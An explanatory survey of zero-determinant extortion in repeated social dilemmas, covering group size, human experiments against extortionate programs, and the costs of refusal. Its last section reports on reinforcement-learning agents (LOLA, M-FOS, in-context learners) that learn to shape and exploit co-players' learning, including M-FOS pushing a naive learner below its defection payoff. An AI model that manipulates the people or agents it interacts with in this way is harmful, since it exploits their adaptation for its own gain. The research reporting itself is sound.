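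A single player has less influence in a larger group. When Ann refuses to babysit, Bea's response takes away everything Ann might have gained by refusing. A family that stops contributing to the playground saves 0.75 points. If one of its neighbours plays the equivalent of tit-for-tat, that neighbour becomes one seventh less likely to contribute, and the family loses less than 0.04 points as a result. An extortioner has even less effect. The seven families playing with an extortioner would together do best if they all contributed, but each of them still gains by refusing.

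The largest extortion factor that one player can enforce also falls as the group grows. These are the limits when contributions double in value:

| Players in the group | Largest χ for one player |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 2.11 |
| Limit for large groups | 2 |

A player at one of these limits can hardly be told apart from a constant defector. If seven families contribute and the eighth never does, the eighth earns 1.75 and the others earn 0.75 each, a ratio of 2.33.

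In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) found that one player can fix the total payoff of all the others only if the group is small or contributions gain little in value. If contributions double in value, the limit is four players, according to Hilbe and colleagues' formula.

Players can extort more if they form an alliance and all use the same strategy. In a group of 20 where contributions are doubled, five allies can claim up to 3 times the outsiders' average surplus, and eight allies up to 6 times. There is no limit once the alliance includes half of the group, or three quarters if contributions are quadrupled.

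Alliances are weaker in the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer bears a cost c and everyone receives a benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, no alliance can get more than 1.5 times what the outsiders get. These proofs cover what allies can enforce once they coordinate, but not how an alliance would form or stay together.

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes how extortioners can also gain a position by being elected. In an experiment, people elected representatives to play for their subgroups. The paper's explanation for their choice of extortioners is that voters want someone who gets the other subgroups to make up any missing contributions while their own subgroup contributes less. Such a representative needs the support of only one side, much like an extortioner in one of two separate populations. But if every subgroup elects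 an extortioner, the extortioners have to play each other.

### Group size and population size

Group size is the number of players in one game, while population size is the number of players among whom strategies spread. In a town of 1,000 people who babysit for each other in pairs, the population size is 1,000 and the group size is two. If all 1,000 people contribute to one park, the group size is also 1,000.

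Population size and group size are easy to confuse. A caption in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) refers to small and large populations, but the simulations it describes kept the population at 100 and varied the group size.

In those simulations, players took part in public goods games where contributions doubled in value. They could always defect, always cooperate, extort, be generous, or use the equivalent of tit-for-tat. Generous players were the most common in groups of fewer than six. In larger groups, defectors and extortioners took over. A lone defector earns more than the residents of a generous population if the group size n satisfies

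$$n > \frac{2\chi-1}{\chi-1}$$

where χ measures how much more of any shortfall the generous player bears than the others do on average. The generous players in the simulations had χ = 1.25, which puts the limit at six. In a group of eleven, χ can be at most about 1.11, so larger groups leave less room for generosity.

Hilbe and colleagues got similar results when any memory-one strategy could arise. They tested 10 million new strategies for each group size, this time with contributions that grew by a factor of 2.4. Average payoffs were close to the maximum in small groups and dropped in larger ones, where extortion and always-defect became more common. Selection still favoured strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift in larger groups, but less strongly. The population spent over 20% of its time near that strategy in groups of fewer than five players, and 12% in groups of seven.

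Extortioners don't earn high payoffs in these larger groups, since few cooperators remain for them to exploit. They persist because they do no worse than defectors, and because the generous players who would displace them in a small group can't withstand defectors in a large one.

Refusing to change strategy also helps a player less in large groups. Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations in which one player kept a fixed strategy while the rest of the group adapted. In small groups, the others tended to cooperate if the fixed strategy was extortionate, generous or the equivalent of tit-for-tat. In groups of eight, their behaviour hardly depended on the fixed player's strategy, except that they defected more against an unconditional cooperator.

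Cooperation declines partly because contributors get back a smaller share of what they put in as groups grow. If contributions are doubled whatever the group's size, a contributor gets back half of its own point in a group of four but only a tenth in a group of 20. Hilbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which win-stay, lose-shift remained successful in large groups when this share stayed constant, which requires a larger multiplier in larger groups. They doubt that many real projects, such as managing a shared resource, become more productive in this way as people join.

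Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, studied public goods games among players whose memories could span any number of rounds. They calculated how likely a randomly chosen cooperative strategy is to resist every possible uncooperative newcomer. Larger groups reduce that likelihood, because punishment has less effect when more people share the consequences. Longer memories increase it, especially in small groups, and often evolved in their model even when remembering lowered a player's payoff.

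Larger populations, by contrast, favoured cooperation in the two-player games that Hilbe and colleagues studied. A town that gains residents may become more cooperative if they still deal with each other in pairs, but less cooperative if they all join the same project. Because the simulations kept the population at 100, they can't show which effect is stronger when population and group size both grow. The section on strategies written by language models also covers large groups.

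The table sets out how each condition affects extortion and how good the evidence is.

| Condition | Effect on extortion | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate populations, equal speed | Succeeds briefly at most, then both sides defect | Weak to moderate: one published run and a simple payoff argument |
| Two separate populations, one much slower | Lasts on the slower side | Weak to moderate: one published run with a 200-fold difference, and a clear mechanism |
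| Extortioners recognise and spare each other | Can last until others fake the tag | Moderate for the payoffs, weak for evolution: no simulation of evolving tags |
| Fixed neighbours, players imitate | Dies out or gives way to defection | Moderate: simulations on two networks agree with results for mixed populations |
| Fixed neighbours, players calculate what pays | Persists alongside cooperation and defection | Moderate: the same two networks, but only three strategies |
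| Larger groups, same population | Becomes more common but earns little | Moderate: two sets of simulations agree, for groups of up to about eight |
| Larger alliances within a group | Allies can enforce a higher χ in public goods games | Strong for what allies can enforce (proof), none for how alliances evolve |
| Larger population, games in pairs | Becomes rarer | Strong: several independent models agree |

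## What happens when the target refuses to give in?

Ann can resist Bea's two-to-one split by babysitting less often. Bea has never threatened her, but Bea's rule works like a threat because Bea never babysits the week after Ann refuses. An ordinary blackmailer usually punishes defiance once, but if Ann keeps refusing, Bea punishes her week after week, and both of them lose.

### What refusal costs, and who pays

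Two neighbours who always help each other together gain 4 points a week. The table shows what percentage of this they still gain when Bea extorts with χ = 2. The percentages are calculated from the payoffs that Hilbe and colleagues published and, in the second row, from the two players' linear relations, rather than measured in experiments.

| Ann's response | Ann's payoff | Bea's payoff | Share of the possible joint gain |
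|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.14 | 2.29 | 86% |
| Generous strategy, χ = 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.42 | 0.84 | 32% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Since Bea always gets twice what Ann gets, Bea loses two points for each point Ann gives up by refusing. If Ann switches from full cooperation to win-stay, lose-shift, she loses 0.72 points a week and Bea loses 1.44. In general, an extortioner loses χ points for each point the opponent gives up, so opponents sacrifice less to punish greedier extortioners. With χ = 10, an opponent who stops cooperating altogether loses only 0.26 points a week, while the extortioner loses 2.58.

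The comparison looks worse for Ann if we measure from fair cooperation, which would give each player 2. When Ann gives in, she gets 0.86 less than that and Bea gets 0.29 more. If Ann plays win-stay, lose-shift instead, she gets 1.58 less and Bea gets 1.16 less. Refusing makes Bea lose too, but Ann recovers none of her own loss unless Bea changes her rule.

### Refusing in a way that rewards fairness

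Bea has a reason to change only if a smaller demand would earn her more. If Ann always defects, no value of χ earns Bea anything. If Ann plays tit-for-tat in a long game, Bea still earns 0 for every χ above 1, and full cooperation returns only if χ is exactly 1. Bea would see no improvement from lowering χ from 10 to 2, and might conclude that concessions don't work.

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for strategies that make greed steadily more expensive. They call a strategy unbending if it meets two conditions when it plays an extortioner:

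$$\frac{\partial \pi_E}{\partial \chi} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial \pi_E}{\partial \phi} = 0$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the extortioner's payoff, and φ is the factor by which an extortioner can scale all the coefficients of its rule without changing the split. Under the first condition, the extortioner earns less whenever it demands more. Against many opponents, scaling changes how much there is to split, but under the second condition the extortioner can't improve its payoff this way.

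Suppose Ann uses the generous strategy (1, 2/7, 1, 2/7). Bea's rule and Ann's rule each enforce a linear relation:

$$\pi_B = \chi\,\pi_A, \qquad \pi_A - 2 = 2(\pi_B - 2)$$

Both relations have to hold, so the two payoffs must be

$$\pi_B = \frac{2\chi}{2\chi-1}, \qquad \pi_A = \frac{2}{2\chi-1}$$

| Bea's χ | Bea's payoff if Ann always cooperates | Bea's payoff if Ann is generous | Ann's payoff if she is generous |
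|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 1.05 | 0.11 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, Bea should be as greedy as possible. Against generous Ann, she earns most with χ = 1, which is tit-for-tat, and each step she lowers χ towards 1 raises her payoff. Ann's strategy is generous but still counts as refusing to give in, because it forgives only two in seven withheld favours. Ann therefore soon withholds favours from an opponent who often withholds them.

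Chen and Fu found several classes of unbending strategy. One contains all zero-determinant strategies whose baseline is above P, from the fully generous ones to those partway between generosity and extortion. Tit-for-tat is a limiting case of this class. Strategies in another class always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never cooperate after exploiting the opponent, with suitable probabilities of cooperating after the other two outcomes. One of these is the PSO Gambler, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), named after particle swarm optimization, the computer search method that produced it for the conventional payoffs.

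Chen and Fu's abstract also lists win-stay, lose-shift, but this strategy qualifies only if T + S is less than 2P. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it doesn't qualify because T + S is 2 and 2P is 0. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, Bea earns 0.84 with χ = 2 and 1.07 with χ = 10, so this form of resistance rewards her for being greedier.

When T + S is less than 2P, players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than players who both defect. An extortioner can then end up with less than its opponent. In Chen and Fu's example (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −3), an extortioner with χ = 2 averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The extortioner still enforces its two-to-one ratio, but since both payoffs are negative, it loses about twice as much as its opponent.

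### When the extortioner won't adapt

An unbending strategy works only on an extortioner who responds to payoffs. If Bea keeps χ at 2 whatever Ann does, generous Ann earns 0.67 a week instead of the 1.14 she could have earned by giving in. Under the conventional payoffs, the PSO Gambler also earns less than it could against a fixed χ = 2 extortioner. It gets 1.5 and the extortioner gets 2.0, whereas an unconditional cooperator would get 2.25 and the extortioner 3.5.

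Press and Dyson considered an extortioner who never changes and an opponent who adapts. Chen and Fu reversed these roles, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. In both cases, the player who doesn't change strategy gets the outcome it wants. Chen and Fu also studied games in which both players adapt at different speeds, and report that unbending players can still bring about fairness while learning quickly, provided they remain partly unbending.

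Even a fixed unbending player can't always get its opponent to cooperate. Chen and Fu simulated a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, in which a learner could choose how often to cooperate after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. Against unbending zero-determinant strategies, the learner always ended up cooperating. Against some strategies of the PSO Gambler's class, a learner who cooperated too little at the start ended up always defecting.

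### People against extortionate programs

In late 2013, Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people refuse in practice by recruiting 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg to play 60 rounds for money. Each student played one of four computer programs, but the instructions didn't specify whether the opponent was a person or a machine. The payoffs were conventional, at €0.10 a point, so mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 a round and mutual defection €0.10.

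The next table compares what each program earned per round with what it would have earned in a long game against someone who always cooperated.

| Program | χ | Payoff if people always cooperated | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | €0.373 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | €0.331 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | €0.300 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | €0.300 | €0.237 |

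The extortionate programs out-earned their human opponents, as the mathematics requires, but they earned less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 68% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

Refusing cost people money. For every 10-percentage-point drop in their cooperation with the strong extortioner, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. Judging by their total earnings, people facing this program made about 13 cents a round; they would have made about 19 by cooperating fully. Those who faced the strongly generous program made about 28 cents.

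People may not have had time to learn that cooperation earned them more, but Hilbe and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions. A reanalysis of the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* shows that full cooperation is both the highest-earning and the fairest response to a generous program, but against an extortionate one it still earns the most while producing the most unequal outcome.

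Many people may have resisted without realising that anything was unfair. On average, participants cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who followed exactly those percentages in a long game would cooperate about 37% of the time with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones. This difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the observed gap. A habit of reciprocating therefore offers considerable protection against extortion, even to someone who doesn't recognise it.

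### Longer games and a known machine

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested whether more time or more information would change the result. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University, each of whom played either the strong extortioner or the strongly generous program from the earlier experiment. Half played at least 60 rounds and the rest at least 500. At each length, half of the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the others knew only that their opponent was fixed. These combinations made eight groups of 32. The table shows which program scored higher.

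| | Students knew it was a program | Students didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generosity |
| 500 rounds | Extortion | Generosity |

In the long game against a known program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than the 3 points a player gets from mutual cooperation.

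Students in this condition cooperated about equally often with the two programs, 68% of the time with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. The generous program lost points because it kept cooperating with students who exploited it. The programs' linear relations imply that students averaged about 2.75 points against the generous program but only 1.65 against the extortioner.

A longer game did not by itself help the extortioner. When students didn't know they were playing a program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500 rounds. People need many rounds to learn that cooperating raises their own payoff when the opponent's moves are partly random, and they seem to learn it only if they have stopped treating the opponent as a person.

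The information Wang and colleagues gave could have affected participants in two ways. People may care less about fairness towards a machine. They may also have understood that refusing a fixed program would achieve nothing, as with Press and Dyson's extortioner who stops watching. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether people would give in as readily to a human who follows a fixed rule.

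Information about an opponent's strategy also mattered in a related experiment between people, in which mutual cooperation gave one player the highest payoff she could hope for but left the other with a reason to demand more. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports that extortionate players who cooperated often enough received more cooperation when the opponent could see their chosen probability of cooperating instead of only the resulting move. An opponent who sees the probability can assess it as an offer, but one who sees only a series of moves may attribute them to bad luck or bad faith.

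### Bonuses for coming out ahead

In these computer experiments, the extortioner couldn't give way. Becks and Milinski (2019) put people on both sides in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, pairing 102 students in Kiel for 49 rounds with the same payoffs in euros. In 15 pairs, players earned only what they made in the game. In another 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of the partner. In the remaining 18, either player could win it.

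| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Payoff per round, without the bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

Becks and Milinski found generous behaviour and no sign of extortion when players had no bonus to win. When a bonus was available, some players behaved much like extortioners, and their partners responded by defecting. This made extortion unprofitable within the game. But players with a bonus to win didn't return cooperation more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and where only one player could win the bonus, the extortioners became less cooperative.

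This is because the difference in average payoffs between the conditions came to about €2 over 49 rounds, so a player could easily afford the partner's resistance for the sake of the €10 bonus. The bonus was more than an average player in those pairs earned from the game itself. Refusal works by reducing what the extortioner earns, and in this experiment the partner could not reduce it enough to outweigh the bonus.

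The result is better evidence about competitive behaviour than about extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. Becks and Milinski chose which players to test for extortion partly by whether they had finished at least 10% ahead. They acknowledge that the behaviour wasn't strict extortion, and that some of these players did worse than their partners when there was little cooperation.

### When refusing costs more

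Refusal also fails when the extortioner can replace the partner who refuses. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had 167 students play 60 rounds in small groups. In each group, one member, called the double player, played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others. In 29 of the groups, a fourth member waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the two partners with the waiting member.

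With this power, 13 of the 29 double players behaved as extortioners, compared with only one of 17 in groups without replacement. Extortioners cooperated in 37% of their games and their partners in 59%. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents a game and their partners 16.1. In the other groups with replacement, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

Bea loses 2 points for each point that Ann gives up. But a double player who replaces a defiant partner soon starts earning again, while the replaced partner earns nothing. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative partner earned €4.59 over the whole experiment, compared with €7.53 in groups without one. The few who openly resisted were usually replaced quickly. In questionnaires afterwards, many replaced players said they regretted how they had started.

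Refusing can also do too much harm to be worthwhile, because everybody would suffer. Milinski and colleagues examined such a case in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, with 630 students in 45 groups. Each player had €40 and could pay part of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €20 per player, everybody kept what remained of their own money. Otherwise, they lost it with 90% probability. Each group played the game three times.

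In a third of the groups, 18 players formed six "countries" of three, each with one representative who paid on its behalf. The first representatives were chosen at random, and the countries could then re-elect or replace them. After the first game, the re-elected representatives were those who had paid in less. In 34 of 42 cases, a selfish representative who won re-election stayed selfish in the next game.

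Across all groups, the fairer players made up for what the selfish ones had withheld in 73 of 135 games, and groups reached the target in 40% of first games and 67% of third games. The pressure to give in was much greater than in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player has €20 left and the group will miss its target unless she adds another €4. If she pays, she keeps €16, but if she refuses, she has only a 10% chance of keeping her €20, which is worth €2 on average. Milinski and colleagues suggest that people accepted extortion here, after resisting it in the earlier experiment, because of these high stakes.

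In large groups of 18 players without representatives, however, the others didn't reliably cover the shortfall, probably because no individual had much influence on the rest. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in having a fixed target, so these results are better evidence of what players lose by refusing than of how people respond to zero-determinant strategies.

### Who benefits from a refusal?

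If Ann and Bea will play together for a long time, Ann may recover what she loses by refusing to give in. Giving in would earn her 1.14 a week throughout. Suppose she instead answers with the generous strategy, earning 0.67 a week until Bea concedes and 2 a week afterward, when both cooperate fully. She earns more than by giving in if Bea concedes within the first 64% of the game. If Ann defects until Bea concedes, she earns nothing in the meantime, so Bea has to concede within the first 43% for Ann to come out ahead.

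If Bea concedes only after she has moved on to other neighbours, Ann is worse off for refusing, but those neighbours benefit. They benefit even if Bea never concedes, because refusals make her rule less profitable, so other people are less likely to copy it.

A few refusers can be enough. Imagine a large population where nearly everyone cooperates fully with everyone else, and a share z of these cooperators refuse to help extortioners at all. With χ = 2, an occasional extortioner earns 16/7 from each cooperator who gives in and nothing from a refuser. The extortioner therefore earns less than the cooperators' 2 points if

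$$\tfrac{16}{7}(1-z) < 2, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad z > \tfrac18$$

In general, the threshold is c(χ − 1)/(χ(b + c)). With these values of b and c, it rises to 22.5% for χ = 10 and never exceeds 25%. If one in four cooperators were a refuser, that would be enough to keep out extortioners of every kind, as long as mistakes don't interrupt cooperation among the others.

However, each refuser would earn more by giving in and leaving others to refuse. If extortioners make up a share x of the population, a refuser earns (8/7)x less per round than a cooperator who gives in. Both get the same from other cooperators, and both benefit when extortioners are scarce. People who copy whoever earns more will therefore copy those who give in. Once the extortioners have gone, refusers and cooperators who give in earn the same, so the share of refusers can drift below the threshold and extortion can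 return.

Selection does reward refusers in a population that contains only them and extortioners, provided that they cooperate with each other. Chen and Fu use a general condition for this. If U stands for the refusers' strategy and E for extortion, then U is the more common of the two in the long run if

$$(N-2)\,\pi_{UU} + N\pi_{UE} \;>\; N\pi_{EU} + (N-2)\,\pi_{EE}$$

where N is the population size and $\pi_{UE}$ is what U earns from E. This holds for any strength of selection and any mutation rate. For the PSO Gambler against a χ = 2 extortioner with the conventional payoffs, the condition requires at least three players. Applying it to the standard donation game gives the following sizes:

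| Response to extortion | Payoff from an extortioner | Payoff from its own kind | Smallest population in which it beats extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.42 | 2 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat, with rare mistakes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Generous strategy, χ = 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |
| Always cooperate | 1.14 | 2 | 5 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | None (a tie) |

Always-cooperate never refuses, yet it becomes more common than extortion in any population of five or more, while always-defect, which always refuses, gains no advantage at any population size. Refusal therefore matters mainly in the smallest populations, where it stops the extortioner from getting ahead.

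Chen and Fu also simulated populations of 100 with several strategies and the conventional payoffs. The PSO Gambler, a generous strategy and tit-for-tat were all more common than average, and extortioners almost vanished when selection was strong. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that in structured populations, the PSO Gambler kept a nearly constant share alongside extortioners and unconditional cooperators, and limited the damage when χ was higher. Both sets of simulations fix the strategies in advance, so they leave out what Chen and Fu name as the main practical obstacles, which are the need to recognise extortion and the fatigue of resisting it.

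The experiments on people hardly test the shared benefit of refusal, because most of them did not extend beyond the pair or group where someone refused. The closest evidence, from the groups with replacement, isn't encouraging. A partner who refused could hold down the double player's income for at most ten rounds before the double player replaced them.

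## Do learning machines discover extortion by themselves?

Press and Dyson found extortion with algebra, and later researchers wrote it into the programs that played against students and against each other. A program that learns by trial and error receives only its score, so researchers can see whether it arrives at extortion without help.

The simplest learning programs arrive at defection instead. A naive learner is a program that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. To see why two of them stop cooperating, suppose Ann babysits with the same probability y every week. Bea returns a favour with probability p and forgives a refusal with probability q. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann averages

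$$3\,\big(q+(p-q)\,y\big)-y$$

so she gains by sitting more often whenever p − q is more than 1/3. But if Bea is a naive learner, she takes y as given. Every evening she sits costs her a point and seems to bring nothing back, so she lowers both p and q. Once p − q is below 1/3, Ann learns to stop sitting too.

### Looking one step ahead

Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy, known as LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). A LOLA agent tries to maximise the score it will get after the opponent's next learning step. If $\theta_B$ and $\theta_A$ are the numbers that define Bea's and Ann's strategies, and $V_B$ and $V_A$ are their expected scores, Bea maximises

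$$V_B\big(\theta_B,\;\theta_A+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_A}V_A(\theta_B,\theta_A)\big)$$

where η is the size of Ann's learning step. The direction of that step depends on Bea's strategy, so Bea can calculate how a change in her own behaviour would alter what Ann learns. Training an agent to take account of this is called opponent shaping.

Suppose y, p and q all start at 1/2 and η is 0.1. A naive Bea calculates that raising either p or q would lower her score at a rate of 0.5. A LOLA Bea calculates that raising p would increase her score at a rate of 0.5, because Ann would then learn to sit more often, and that raising q would lower it at a rate of 1.5. She therefore returns more favours and forgives fewer refusals, which moves her towards tit-for-tat.

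Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that they could do this without direct access to each other's parameters, because a version of the method estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves.

But LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. According to *COLA* (2022), the agents behave "arrogantly", as if they could shape the opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

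Trying to force an opponent to give way can be disastrous in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues found that LOLA agents tended to go straight to make the opponent swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −86 against each other.

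### An agent that found extortion

Lu and colleagues built M-FOS, a method that looks ahead by many learning steps rather than one, as LOLA does. They treated each complete repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent updated its strategy, and M-FOS observed the result and chose its own strategy for the next one. M-FOS was rewarded for its total score over 100 of these updates, so a lower score early on could increase its reward if it changed the opponent in a way that led to higher scores later. The method did not need a description of how the opponent learned.

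The next table shows average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues used payoffs from −3 to 0. Adding 2 to each gives the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
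| M-FOS and naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have by always defecting. No extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense could achieve this, because an opponent who always defects against an extortioner gets at least 0. M-FOS did it by exploiting the time the learner needed to adapt. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then alternated between a strategy close to extortion and plain defection.

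Bea could do the same to Ann. Once Ann sits every week, Bea earns 3 − p, so she wants p to be as low as possible. If Ann learns instantly, Bea has to keep p above 1/3 so that Ann continues to cooperate, which makes Bea an extortioner. If Ann learns slowly, Bea can set p to 0 for a while, collect 3 points a week, and start returning favours again before Ann gives up.

To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and took a thousand learning steps towards the best reply before playing. Against this opponent, M-FOS averaged 1.29 on the table's scale. They also plotted the pairs of payoffs that were possible when an opponent faced the strategy M-FOS had learned. The points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would for an extortioner. If the opponent cooperated nearly all the time, an average of 1.29 corresponds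 to an extortion factor of about 3.

Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover zero-determinant extortion. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases where AI systems surprised their developers, reports that the researchers hadn't expected this and that M-FOS was given no prior knowledge of the strategy. But the researchers chose an opponent that always came close to its best reply, the kind that extortion exploits best. Against an ordinary naive learner, M-FOS found a strategy with a higher payoff than extortion.

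The results also depended on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. They used two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With one method, M-FOS exploited LOLA, as the table shows. With the other, both agents averaged slightly under 1, close to full cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained them mostly against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents, because learning against each other from the start tends to be unstable.

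### How extortion could produce cooperation

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025 for why agents that shape each other's learning come to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, summarise it in three steps:

1. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, because the learner responds by cooperating more.
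2. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards more cooperation.
3. Training therefore leads to cooperation if the population contains both kinds of agent. Naive learners give the others a reason to learn extortion instead of defection, and meetings between extortioners turn extortion into cooperation.

The second step seems to contradict what happens when two of Bea's copiers meet. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) also says that two extortioners end up defecting against each other. This is true if their rules are fixed, but the outcome can change if they keep learning.

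Suppose Ann and Bea are both extortioners. Both sit in the first week, and after that each returns a favour with probability $p_A$ or $p_B$ and never forgives a refusal. The favours eventually stop. Adding up the expected number of favours before then gives Ann a total of

$$\frac{2+3p_B-p_A}{1-p_A\,p_B}$$

With both probabilities at 5/7, each player collects 7 points before cooperation breaks down. If Ann raises hers to 6/7, she collects about 8.5 and Bea about 9.9. Ann gains because her extra favours keep the exchange going longer. She gains by raising $p_A$ whenever $p_B$ is more than 1/3, which is true of every extortioner of this kind. The same holds for Bea, so if both keep adjusting, both strategies can move towards tit-for-tat. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen's model of gradual evolution from extortion to generosity relies on a similar incentive.

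The process in this example could also fail. If both players start by defecting, neither ever has a favour to return, so neither has any experience that would lead it to raise its probabilities. The LOLA agents' crashes in chicken also show that two agents trying to shape each other may not reach a good outcome.

### Agents that adapt within a game

In M-FOS, the extortioner looked ahead over many games, while its victim updated after each one. Weis and colleagues asked whether cooperation could arise without dividing the agents into two types.

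The agents were small neural networks that take in the entire history of a game before each move. Such a network can learn in context, meaning it adapts during a game even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Within a game, it can behave like a naive learner. Between games, training changes its weights, so it can learn to exploit other agents' adaptation. Each agent can therefore be both victim and extortioner.

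Each game lasted 100 rounds and used the payoffs of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and the other half against a memory-one player with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, makes moves more likely if they led to higher scores than expected. The other method, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the moves and payoffs of a game. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts towards the move that does better. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

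In two variations, they ended in mutual defection instead:

| Training | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, not identified | Cooperation |
| Mixed opponents, identified at the start of each game | Mutual defection |
| Only another learning agent as opponent | Mutual defection |

In the second row, the agent received either a random opponent's exact probabilities or a signal that it faced another learner, so it no longer had to adapt in order to discover who it was playing. Weis and colleagues conclude that this need to adapt is critical, because an agent that doesn't respond to its opponent within a game can't be pushed into cooperating.

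It seems unlikely that agents learn to cooperate from the random players and carry the habit over to other learners. That explanation would be simpler, but most random players don't reward cooperation. Some respond only to the opponent's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Against these players, cooperating scores higher than defecting in this game only if p − q is more than 1/2, which is true of one in eight. Partway through training, the agents also defected heavily once they had identified a random player who didn't behave like tit-for-tat.

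Still, neither variation removed extortion alone. In the last row, for agents trained by prediction, Weis and colleagues also replaced the network's initial training games with random sequences of moves. The two variations therefore show that mixed, unidentified opponents matter, but not that extortion is the reason.

The better evidence for extortion comes from experiments that trained agents in stages. Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against random memory-one players. It learned to find a good reply to each opponent within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share of the payoffs by exploiting the frozen agent's tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two agents that had learned to do this against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then from one game to the next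 as training changed their weights.

Weis and colleagues use "extortion" more loosely than Press and Dyson do. They infer it from the unequal split and don't show that the payoffs lie on a line. The prediction-based extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, more than its opponent but less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, but its irregular behaviour suggested a complicated trick that worked on that particular opponent.

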